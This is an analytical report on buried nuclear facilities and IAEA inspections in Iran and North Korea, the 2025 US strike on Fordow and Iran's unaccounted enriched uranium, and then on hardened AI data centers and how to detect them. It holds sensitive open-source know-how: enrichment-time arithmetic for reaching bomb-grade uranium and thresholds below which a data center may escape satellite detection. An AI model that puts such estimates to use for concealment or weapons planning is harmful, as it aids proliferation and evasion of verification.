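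The IAEA could not inspect the suspected underground reactor site at Kumchang-ri, North Korea. In 1993 it had asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste stores at Yongbyon, and North Korea had refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal between North Korea and the United States, ended that crisis. North Korea froze its known plutonium program in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and the deal postponed full IAEA inspections. The United States argued that a secret reactor at Kumchang-ri would violate the deal, but it had no right under the deal to enter a suspicious tunnel and had to negotiate access.

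North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 it agreed to invite American delegations without that payment, and the United States promised to take steps to improve relations and to help with a potato-growing project. The United States also gave about 600,000 tons of food aid around that time. American officials insisted that the food was humanitarian aid, not payment for the visit, though North Korea had good reason to see it as payment.

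An American team spent several days at the site in May 1999 and found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex. The State Department concluded that the complex contained no reactor or plutonium separation plant and that its layout was unsuitable for a reactor. The department could not rule out that North Korea had intended some other nuclear use. A second team visited in May 2000 and found the tunnels largely unchanged.

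North Korea had nine months between the newspaper story and the first visit, long enough to remove equipment. But a reactor needs foundations, cooling and heavy shielding, and it would have been hard to remove all of that and leave only plain tunnels. The visits were good evidence of what the site was in 1999, but much weaker evidence of what North Korea had once planned for it.

North Korea's enrichment plants are in ordinary buildings. In his June 2025 statement, Grossi called the undeclared enrichment facilities at Kangson and Yongbyon a serious concern. The IAEA was also monitoring the construction of a new building at Yongbyon with dimensions and features similar to those of the Kangson plant.

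### Comparing the cases

| Site | Buried or surface | Declared? | Open to inspectors? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, to February 2003 | Buried | No | No | Exiles exposed it; Iran accepted the modified code |
| Natanz, 2003 to June 2025 | Buried | Yes | Yes | Regular inspections |
| Kalaye Electric | Surface | No | Late, after refitting | Part of the 2005 non-compliance finding |
| Lavisan-Shian, Varamin, Marivan, Turquzabad | Surface | No | Late, after Iran had cleared all or part of the sites | 2025 non-compliance finding |
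| Isfahan tunnels, storage areas | Buried | Yes, as parts of four facilities | Not since June 2025 | IAEA requests refused |
| IFEP | Probably buried | Yes | Never | "Increasingly concerned" in November 2026 |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Buried | No; duty to declare depends on use | Never | No answer about its purpose |
| Kumchang-ri | Buried | No | To American teams, twice | Empty tunnels |
| Kangson and the Yongbyon enrichment plants | Surface | No | No | "Serious concern" |

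A site's depth alone is a poor guide to how its case turned out. Inspectors visited one buried site routinely for two decades, and another turned out to be empty. Both of the Board's non-compliance findings against Iran drew on work done in surface buildings, and Turquzabad came under suspicion even though it was on the surface. At Natanz and Kumchang-ri, the worst suspicions about the tunnels eased once outsiders could go inside.

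Whether a site was declared predicts the outcome better, but IFEP shows why declaration isn't enough. Iran has declared the plant, and the IAEA counts it as one of Iran's four declared enrichment facilities, yet the agency knows less about it than about the undeclared warehouse at Turquzabad, where inspectors took samples. A declaration gives inspectors a location and the right to go there, but if the state then keeps them out, they learn little more than the site's name. In these cases, the IAEA was reassured when a state declared a site and inspectors then visited it.

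Depth still matters in two ways. Digging attracts attention, as it did at Kumchang-ri and Pickaxe Mountain, and can justify asking what a site is for even when it is weak evidence of the answer. Depth also hides activity from overhead images, which are the next-best source when inspectors are shut out. The IAEA has no access to Kangson or Pickaxe Mountain, but it could recognize a building like the one at Kangson from the air, while it has no such clue to what Iran is building inside the mountain. Being able to see a building is only a modest advantage, since outside analysts argued for years about whether Kangson was an enrichment plant.

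The cases are few, and nearly all come from Iran, which has an unusually long record of disputes with the IAEA. They also overlap, since Iran moved equipment from Varamin to Turquzabad, and IFEP may be in the same tunnels as the stored uranium. A state that hides surface sites is likely to be uncooperative about its tunnels too, so some of the apparent effect of declaration may be due to Iran's general conduct. At Kumchang-ri, the only buried site outside Iran among these cases, American officials rather than the IAEA decided what would satisfy them.

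The table is also biased because it includes only sites that somebody found, and adding more such cases wouldn't fix this. It omits any tunnel that no satellite, defector or spy has noticed, and any such tunnel would be the kind of site where depth helped concealment most.

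## What did the 2025 strikes do to Fordow, and to the reasons for declaring a site?

Inspectors had been visiting Fordow for more than fifteen years when American aircraft bombed it early on 22 June 2025. Israel had been attacking Iran since 13 June but had no bomb that could reach the underground halls. The American attack probably wrecked the plant, and no inspector has been inside since. The attack also strengthened the argument that telling inspectors about a site helps an enemy destroy it, an argument Iran could have made in 2009 but mostly didn't.

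### Twelve bombs down two shafts

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and General Dan Caine, the country's top military officer, described the raid a few hours later in *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). Seven B-2 stealth bombers flew for 18 hours from the United States, while others headed west over the Pacific as a decoy. The seven began dropping 14 Massive Ordnance Penetrator bombs, which the United States had never used in combat, shortly after 2 a.m. in Iran. Twelve fell on Fordow and two on Natanz, according to an American official quoted in PBS's *Pentagon lays out details about military tactics used in U.S. strikes*. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at surface buildings at Isfahan, the third target.

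Four days later, Hegseth and Caine (2025), in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman*, explained how the bombs got into the mountain. The planners aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts, which Iran had covered with concrete in the days before the attack. At each shaft, the first bomb broke the concrete cap. The next four went down the opening at more than 300 meters a second and exploded inside. The sixth was a backup in case an earlier one failed. Caine said most of the damage came from blast and pressure running through the open tunnels.

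Before the attack, analysts mostly compared the thickness of the rock with the distance a bomb could penetrate. But people and machines underground need air, and a shaft that supplies it is a weak point however deep the halls are. The depth still mattered, because only one country had a suitable bomb.

### How badly was the plant damaged?

No outsider has published an account of the halls since the attack. Caine said that the armed forces leave it to the intelligence agencies to judge the results of their strikes. He was confident that the bombs had hit their aim points and exploded, but his account of the damage inside was based largely on computer models.

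| Who | Judgment | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| US armed forces, 22 June | "Extremely severe damage" | All three sites |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked that week | Setback of months | Iran's nuclear program |
| Director of the CIA, 25 June | Key sites destroyed, years to rebuild | Several sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Plant "inoperable" | Fordow |
| Head of Israel's armed forces | Setback of years | Iran's nuclear program |
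| Iran's foreign ministry | "Badly damaged" | Iran's nuclear sites |
| David Albright, independent analyst | "Effectively destroyed" | Centrifuge enrichment program |
| IAEA | "Very significant damage" expected | Fordow |

Hegseth read out many of these judgments on 26 June to rebut the Defense Intelligence Agency's leaked estimate, which CBS News and other outlets had reported. He chose ones that supported him, but his criticism of the estimate was reasonable. The agency's analysts had written it a day and a half after the strike, rated their confidence as low and said they needed weeks to gather the data. By Hegseth's account, they also thought severe damage was likely.

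The published estimates disagree less than they seem to, because some concern the damage to Fordow and others concern how soon Iran could make bomb material. Fordow could be useless for years and Iran could still make bomb material within months, if it had kept its enriched uranium and had enough centrifuges elsewhere. The published judgments about Fordow itself agree fairly well. Grossi based the IAEA's judgment on the physics of centrifuges, which spin so fast that strong vibration can ruin them without a direct hit. The IAEA also had less at stake than either side in whether the bombs had worked, but it inferred the damage from satellite pictures and the size of the explosions, and it has not been able to check.

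Iran has done some work outside the plant. *Iran Update*, a bulletin from July 2025, reported new access roads and soil over the bomb craters. It cited an expert who thought Iran had reached the eastern tunnel entrance, though perhaps not the tunnel behind it. In May 2026 Iran placed earth banks, rocks and other obstacles along the roads to the entrances, according to an analysis by Albright's institute that Ynet reported. The obstacles create sharp turns that would slow vehicles without stopping them. They might be meant to hinder a ground raid, but they don't show that anything valuable is left inside.

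On 21 June 2026 the tunnel entrances were still covered with earth. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* cited a CNN study of satellite images that found no repair work at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan. That is the most recent detailed evidence on the plant, and it makes large-scale enrichment there very unlikely. It is unknown whether any centrifuges or uranium survive inside.

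There is no public evidence that anyone bombed Fordow again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In its June 2026 list of nuclear sites affected by that war, the IAEA reported damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor and the heavy water plant at Khondab, but nothing at Fordow. A heavy strike there would probably have left marks visible in satellite images. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters story from November, went further, saying there had been no major strikes on Iranian nuclear sites since June 2025. That depends on what counts as major, since the IAEA described the damage at Khondab as severe.

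### The missing uranium

Losing track of Iran's enriched uranium may matter more than the damage to the plant. The table gives the IAEA's estimate of the stock held as uranium gas on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. Iran held another 834.4 kg in other forms.

| Enrichment | Uranium |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

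Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%. The remaining 8 kg is an estimate based on what Iran had reported and how the plants had been running.

Enriching this material to bomb grade would take very little further work. Making 25 kg of 93% uranium, the amount assumed earlier for one bomb, takes about 46 kg of 60% uranium and 70 SWU by the standard formula for separative work, if the waste is left at 20%. Fordow as Iran declared it in 2009, with 3,000 centrifuges at 0.8 SWU a year each, could have done that in about eleven days. Starting from 5% uranium, it would have needed seven months. A single cascade of 174 such machines would need about half a year to make the same amount from 60% uranium. A room for 174 machines is much easier to hide than a plant like Fordow. The whole stock of 60% uranium would be enough for nine bombs and most of the material for another.

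Nobody outside Iran can say where the uranium is. Trump wrote after the raid that Iran had taken nothing out of Fordow because moving anything would have been too slow and dangerous. That may be right, but on 13 June, the first day of the war, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had written to Grossi that Iran would adopt "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi answered the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility.

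This exchange shows the conflict between protection and declaration more clearly than anything in 2009. Unlike a plant under rock, a steel cylinder of uranium gas in a warehouse is safe from attack mainly if nobody knows which warehouse it is in. Iran therefore had a much better military reason to hide the uranium than it ever had to hide Fordow. But inspectors also needed to find that uranium more than any other material, and the safeguards agreement makes no exception for a country under attack.

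By September 2025 the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge, its unbroken record of where declared material and equipment are. It had lost this record for Iran's centrifuges years earlier and does not expect to restore it. The record for uranium may be easier to restore, because the IAEA knows roughly how much there was. If Iran showed inspectors the cylinders, they could measure the contents and compare the total with the earlier amount. But some cylinders may have leaked or be buried under rubble, and inspectors would find it hard to tell uranium lost that way from uranium that Iran had taken.

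Under the IAEA's guidelines, inspectors should verify such highly enriched uranium every month. By November 2026 they had not done so for seventeen months.

### Inspectors shut out

The IAEA stopped inspections, with Iran's agreement, when the attacks began, and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until the Supreme National Security Council judged that Iran's conditions had been met. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

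On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. It covered all declared facilities and material, including the bombed sites, and Iran agreed to report on the condition of those sites and the uranium in them. By 7 November the report had not arrived, and the IAEA reminded Iran that the safeguards agreement required it "without delay". On 19 November Grossi told the Board of Governors that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but that they needed much more.

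The Board adopted a resolution the next day, asking the IAEA for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. Britain's ambassador introduced it on behalf of the United States, Britain, France and Germany (Kitsell, 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*). The same day, Iran declared the 72-day-old Cairo agreement terminated. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that the attacks had caused the whole situation (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*).

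| Period | Undamaged facilities | Bombed facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Until 12 June 2025 | Inspections | Inspections |
| 13 June to early September 2025 | Bushehr power plant only | None |
| September 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 12 of 13, at least once | None |
| Since 28 February 2026 | Bushehr only | None |

The Cairo agreement therefore made some difference at the undamaged facilities but none at Fordow. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. Iran answered on 2 February that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva that month. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped for a second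 time.

Inspectors have since returned only to Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel and matters much less for making bombs. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in which Iran promised to leave its nuclear program unchanged, but that did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites. In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency said it could resume work at short notice. Iran told the agency that the situation would not change until its "root causes" were addressed, Associated Press reported, though Iran also reaffirmed that it would resume full safeguards once conditions allowed.

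Grossi told reporters on 18 November that the IAEA did not know where Iran's nuclear material was, and that Iran now made the inspectors' return part of a wider deal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026). At the Board the next day, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to visiting the bombed sites. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, reported Najafi's reply that holding Iran responsible confused cause and effect and blamed the victim.

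Najafi is right about much of the sequence. Inspectors were in Fordow on 10 June 2025, and they would probably have returned that month if nobody had attacked. But Iran had given up the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1 four years before the attacks, and the Board had found it in non-compliance the day before Israel struck. The attacks explain why inspectors lost access to Fordow, but even before then the IAEA did not know how many centrifuges Iran had built.

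### Did declaring Fordow make it a target?

Declaring a plant clearly doesn't protect it from attack. The IAEA says the June 2025 attacks affected eight of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, and Iran says a ninth, its new enrichment plant at Isfahan, was also attacked. Inspections didn't protect Osirak in 1981 either. The evidence that declaring a plant makes an attack more likely is much weaker.

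Israel and the United States seem to have chosen targets by what each site did. Inspectors knew about both the eight sites they hit and the 13 they left alone. The eight include all three working enrichment plants, four plants that converted uranium or made fuel, and an unfinished heavy water reactor. The 13 include research reactors, laboratories, a waste store and Bushehr. The attackers also hit workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan that had made or tested centrifuge parts. The IAEA had not been able to verify this work since 2021, but that did not protect the workshops. This is an imperfect test of whether concealment protects a site, because inspectors had learned the locations of some workshops through the 2015 nuclear deal.

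Pickaxe Mountain, which Iran has never opened to inspectors, is better evidence for the claim. It appears to have escaped the bombing, and construction there has sped up. Spencer Faragasso of Albright's institute, quoted by Ynet, called it an "insurance policy" in case negotiations fail. Its location is known, as Trump's threat to strike it shows, so if it has been spared, the thickness of the rock and the fact that it is unfinished are likelier reasons than the lack of a declaration. A planner in Tehran could still compare it with Fordow and conclude that secrecy protects a site.

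The Americans also knew where Fordow was. The CIA had watched the site since 2006, three years before Iran declared it. At the June 2025 briefing, Caine pointed to the three ventilation openings in a picture that he dated to June 2008, more than a year before the declaration. He also said that a specialist in buried targets began studying the site in 2009 and watched Iran dig, build and install equipment there for over fifteen years. The attackers could have found their aim points without help from inspectors. Israel may also have had sources inside. In Maariv's *המתקן בלב ההר האיראני והחשיפה של יוסי כהן*, Yossi Cohen, a former head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, says of Fordow that "we toured there". Cohen has reasons to boast, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

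Inspections may still have helped the attackers. IAEA reports described the two halls, gave the number of cascades in each and identified which ones were producing uranium enriched to 60%. That would have helped someone decide how important Fordow was, even if it didn't help them aim. No one has produced evidence that the military planners used confidential inspection data.

The attackers gave reasons unrelated to Fordow's status as a declared site. Hegseth cited the threat from Iran's nuclear program, the defense of Israel and American troops, and Iran's failure to accept a deal within Trump's 60-day deadline. A reporter pointed out that American intelligence agencies had judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Hegseth replied only that Trump had looked at all the information and concluded that the program was a threat.

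Inspections supplied some of the case for war. When Israel attacked on 13 June, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, which is about what the IAEA's published figures implied. If inspectors had never measured the stock, he would have lacked that number, but he might have been no less alarmed, since governments that can't see a program often assume the worst about it. The period since the strikes is a rough test of this. Inspectors have learned almost nothing about Iran's uranium for a year and a half, yet in November 2026 Reuters reported mounting speculation about new strikes.

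Caine also used Fordow's depth as evidence against it, telling reporters that nobody builds an underground complex with centrifuges "in a mountain for any peaceful purpose". This is a poor argument, since a state that expects an attack has reason to bury a civilian plant too. But it shows the risk of hardening a declared site, because an attacker may treat the hardening as proof of guilt, whatever inspectors have found inside.

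### Iran's better argument

Iran's complaint is more persuasive about what inspectors would reveal now. In a statement to member states in November 2026, Iran said it had no solid guarantee that information from inspections "would not be used for further attacks". The United States sits on the IAEA's Board and receives the agency's reports. It was also offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, which suggests that it had serious gaps in its knowledge.

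If inspectors visited Fordow and reported that half the centrifuges could be repaired, or that the uranium cylinders were intact, their report would show the United States whether its bombs had worked and help it decide whether to strike again. The IAEA could not easily keep these findings from its Board, because the purpose of the visit is to find out what happened to the uranium. Iran has less reason to worry about this at the undamaged facilities, and it did let inspectors into nearly all of those before the war resumed.

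It still justifies negotiating over how inspectors report, but not refusing them for as long as a threat lasts. Any state with a powerful enemy could use the same excuse, as with the secrecy before 2009, and hiding highly enriched uranium would give that enemy a stronger motive to attack. The IAEA has suggested starting with smaller technical steps. For example, Iran could send the overdue written report on the bombed facilities, which would at least give inspectors something to check later.

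Independent analysts have supported both views of what openness does. Barzashka and Oelrich had expected openness to protect Iran better than digging. Nobody bombed Fordow for more than fifteen years after its declaration, though the rock and the negotiations may have protected it more than the inspections did. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the Israeli attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons program it had not been pursuing before, using a slower technical route. Her finding shows how an attack on an inspected plant can persuade a government to hide the next one, but it doesn't show that declaring Osirak caused the attack.

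Iran and other states may now be drawing the same conclusion. Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that the conflict was damaging the safeguards system itself. A state that declares a plant gives up secrecy about where it is and what it does. If the state gets no protection in return, it has less reason to declare the plant.

### The General Conference resolutions

The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its member states, has tried to offer such protection. In resolutions of 1985 and 1990, it called any armed attack or threat against "nuclear facilities devoted to peaceful purposes" a violation of the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA's own statute. In the 1990 resolution, it also said that an attack on a safeguarded facility, one that the IAEA inspects, would require the UN Security Council to act immediately.

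Grossi recalled these resolutions to the Board on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. Nine days later the United States bombed three of the sites. The resolutions contain no penalty, and the General Conference cannot bind its members on such a matter. The resolutions also protect only peaceful facilities and do not specify who decides whether a facility is peaceful. Caine's remark about the mountain shows how easily an attacker can decide this for itself. Binding law offers narrower protection. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives special protection to nuclear power stations but does not mention enrichment plants, and neither the United States nor Israel has ratified it.

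The United States supported the Security Council's condemnation of the attack on Osirak. The Council did not condemn the attacks of June 2025, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution that did. In September 2025 Iran and several partners, including Russia and China, proposed a new General Conference resolution against attacks on safeguarded nuclear sites. Iran withdrew it before the vote, after the United States lobbied against it.

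The resolutions have given the IAEA's head clear language for objecting to attacks, and they support Iran's complaint that it was wronged, but there is no sign that they have ever stopped an attack.

### The India–Pakistan lists

India and Pakistan made a narrower promise that has held so far. In the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Osirak. The two governments signed an agreement on 31 December 1988, and it took effect in January 1991. Each promises not to destroy or damage the other's nuclear facilities, directly or indirectly, and not to encourage anyone else to do so. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories and stores of radioactive material, whether or not they are peaceful.

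India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities, with latitudes and longitudes, every 1 January since 1992, including in 2026. The exchanges continued through the Kargil war of 1999, the military standoff of 2001 and 2002, and the air strikes of 2019. In May 2025 India bombed Pakistani air bases, and rumors spread that it had also hit a suspected nuclear store in the Kirana Hills. A senior Indian air force officer publicly denied it. Neither country is known to have attacked the other's nuclear facilities.

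It is hard to say how much of this is due to the agreement. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, each could retaliate severely for a strike on its reactors, and fallout could drift back across the border. These dangers might have deterred such strikes even without the lists. The agreement probably helps in a crisis by making the limit explicit, so that a commander who hits a listed site cannot claim not to have known what it was.

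The lists are weak as declarations. The two governments don't publish them, no inspector checks them, and each side reportedly left out an enrichment plant in the first exchange. The agreement gives a state a reason to list a plant, because the other side can't bomb a listed plant and then claim ignorance. But it provides no way to find a plant that the state prefers to hide.

Still, India and Pakistan give the coordinates of their plants directly to the country most likely to bomb them. Iran says it cannot safely do this even through the IAEA. In exchange, India and Pakistan each get a promise that the other will not attack, and each has plants of its own to protect. Iran declared Fordow to an agency whose Board includes the United States and received no such promise. A similar arrangement would be hard to reach. India and Pakistan each accept that the other will keep running its nuclear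 plants, whereas the United States and Israel bombed Fordow because they did not want Iran to have it.

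## Why would anyone bury a data center, and would it stay hidden?

Iran said it built Fordow inside a mountain because it feared an air attack. Companies that build data centers had little reason to fear one until 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went back to war with Iran. Before sunrise, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an Iranian news agency claimed Iran had aimed at the Bahrain site too. These were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war.

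### From drone strikes to bunkers

The strikes interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. RUSI's analysts thought Iran wanted to cause this kind of disruption and to make it costly for Gulf states to host American technology companies. Iran said it wanted to find out how the sites supported enemy forces. The analysts thought it very unlikely that Iran knew beforehand whether American or Israeli forces were using the sites.

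In July Iran fired cruise missiles at the Bahrain site and claimed to have destroyed it, though Amazon had moved its operations elsewhere in early April, according to *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026). By August Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the region, including one in Iran, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, a CNN story in Egypt Independent (2026). In September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

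The UAE is reconsidering its plan to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus with American partners on a single 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. Officials will probably spread most of it across the country and may put some of it underground, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed sources. They are also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reported that parts of Dubai's new main airport might go underground too.

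The campus's location was not public, but Iran had already found it. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the building site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near the air base at Al Dhafra. The UAE's motive for digging is therefore protection from an enemy that already knows the location. It has no obvious reason to hide the sites from the United States, whose companies supply the chips.

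Burying the server halls would leave other parts of the site vulnerable. Kahn noted that data centers depend on outdoor chillers, generators and gas turbines, and quoted an analyst who thought that destroying some of the chillers could shut down a whole site. A buried data center would still need somewhere to release its heat, and when the United States bombed Fordow, it aimed at the ventilation shafts.

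A bunker is also expensive. Larry Hall, whose Kansas company sells bunker space, told Jones (2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*) that a hardened underground data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice the price of a new one above ground. A large shelter might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. Hall expected construction to take over three years, compared with one and a half to three on the surface. These are a salesman's estimates. Jones found that few companies were building underground.

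Most companies can protect their data more cheaply by keeping copies in several places than by burying a data center. Copies work well for a bank's records but are less useful to a government that wants to finish a large training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model), because a spare set of chips would cost as much as the first.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Such a government might also have more determined enemies than a cloud company does. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the leading powers will sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to build it might gain lasting military dominance, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals would want to stop the project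 in either case.

If every government expects this, none can count on finishing such a project, and each has a reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. They describe steps that escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally missile strikes on data centers, though they think the strikes would probably be unnecessary.

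The threat of a strike only works while the data center is vulnerable, so a government that meant to go ahead anyway would have a reason to put its chips under rock. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this would succeed. They estimate that a buried data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and adding many more chips later could be close to impossible. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and rock does not stop hackers or disloyal employees. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, damaged centrifuges in underground halls at Natanz.

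They do not show how they estimated the time and cost, and the cost may be less of an obstacle than they suggest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, puts a 10-megawatt data center at roughly 2,000 square meters. At that density, a 1-gigawatt cluster like the first phase of the Emirati campus would need about 200,000 square meters, or 2.15 million square feet. At Hall's price, the shelter would cost about $4.3 billion, a seventh of the $30 billion planned for that phase. Protection against the heaviest American bombs would cost more than Hall's concrete, but a rich government could probably afford it. The delay is a stronger deterrent, because a state that spends several extra years digging may lose the AI race.

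Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses, so that each stayed exposed to the other's weapons. They worry that even a rumor of fortification could alarm a rival. Barak used the same reasoning when he warned about a "zone of immunity" at Fordow.

The Gulf strikes show the difficulty with such a ban. Iran's drones hit data centers and interrupted ordinary banking and payments, and the owners had good reason to want stronger roofs. An agreement could perhaps allow protection against small drones but forbid protection against the largest bombs. A government that fears an unjustified attack from a major power would still object, as Iran did.

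### Data centers that are already underground

Companies have run data centers underground for years, mostly for commercial reasons. In Stockholm, the internet provider Bahnhof keeps customers' servers in Pionen, a Cold War civil defense shelter. Iron Mountain, an American records-storage company, has a data center in a former limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania. In Norway, Lefdal Mine Datacenter rents out space in an old olivine mine, and Green Mountain does the same in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger. Both use cold fjord water for cooling. The Chinese internet company Tencent has put servers in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou province.

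These sites offer physical security, a steady temperature and, in the old mines and shelters, space that is already excavated. Their owners publicize them to attract customers. An underground data center is therefore poor evidence that its owner has something to hide. An inspectorate that treated every such site as suspicious would spend much of its time checking facilities that store company backups.

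### How large must a data center be for satellites to find it?

Analysts recognize data centers in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Computer chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a larger data center needs larger machinery to remove it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared facilities of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip).

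| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Visible from above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Yes, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Yes, but hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Small packaged units | Nothing distinctive |

The largest of these stands out because there are too many cooling towers for the size of the building. About 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square meters is unusual enough for an analyst to pick out.

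Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite imagery reliably reveals data centers above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, but may miss smaller ones. This threshold comes from a single test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the true limit might be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in public research.

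Electricity records can help investigators find a data center if the power company cooperates. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts. A steady 10-megawatt load is a reason to investigate a site, but it does not show that the site is training AI.

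Another approach is to trace the chips. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, leaving 4.5 million, or 22%. Of these, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000, though nothing suggests that anyone has gathered that many in secret.

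It is also easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI had traced only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings. It was looking only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. But an inspectorate starting today would begin with a list of owners and have to ask most of them where they keep their chips.

### 100,000 chips and 3,000 centrifuges

Fordow's power use was small. Centrifuges spin in a near vacuum and need little electricity once they are up to speed. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) gives 200 watts for each P-2, a Pakistani model. At that rate, Fordow's 3,000 machines would have used about 0.6 megawatts. The estimate is rough because Iran based its IR-1 on an earlier Pakistani machine, the P-1, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*.

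Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts. The rest of the servers and the network between them bring the total to about 150 megawatts, or perhaps 200 with newer chips. The table uses 150 megawatts for the data center. The last row shows how much water would have to flow through the cooling system if the water warmed by 10°C.

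| | Fordow, 3,000 centrifuges | Cluster of 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Power per machine | 200 W | 1,500 W, including its share of other equipment |
| Total power | 0.6 MW | 150 MW |
| Waste heat | About 0.6 MW | About 150 MW |
| Cooling water | 14 liters per second | 3,600 liters per second |

The cluster uses about 250 times as much power as Fordow and gives off about 250 times as much heat. Its cooling water would fill an Olympic swimming pool every 12 minutes. Even if each IR-1 used three times as much power as a P-2, the cluster would use more than 80 times as much as Fordow.

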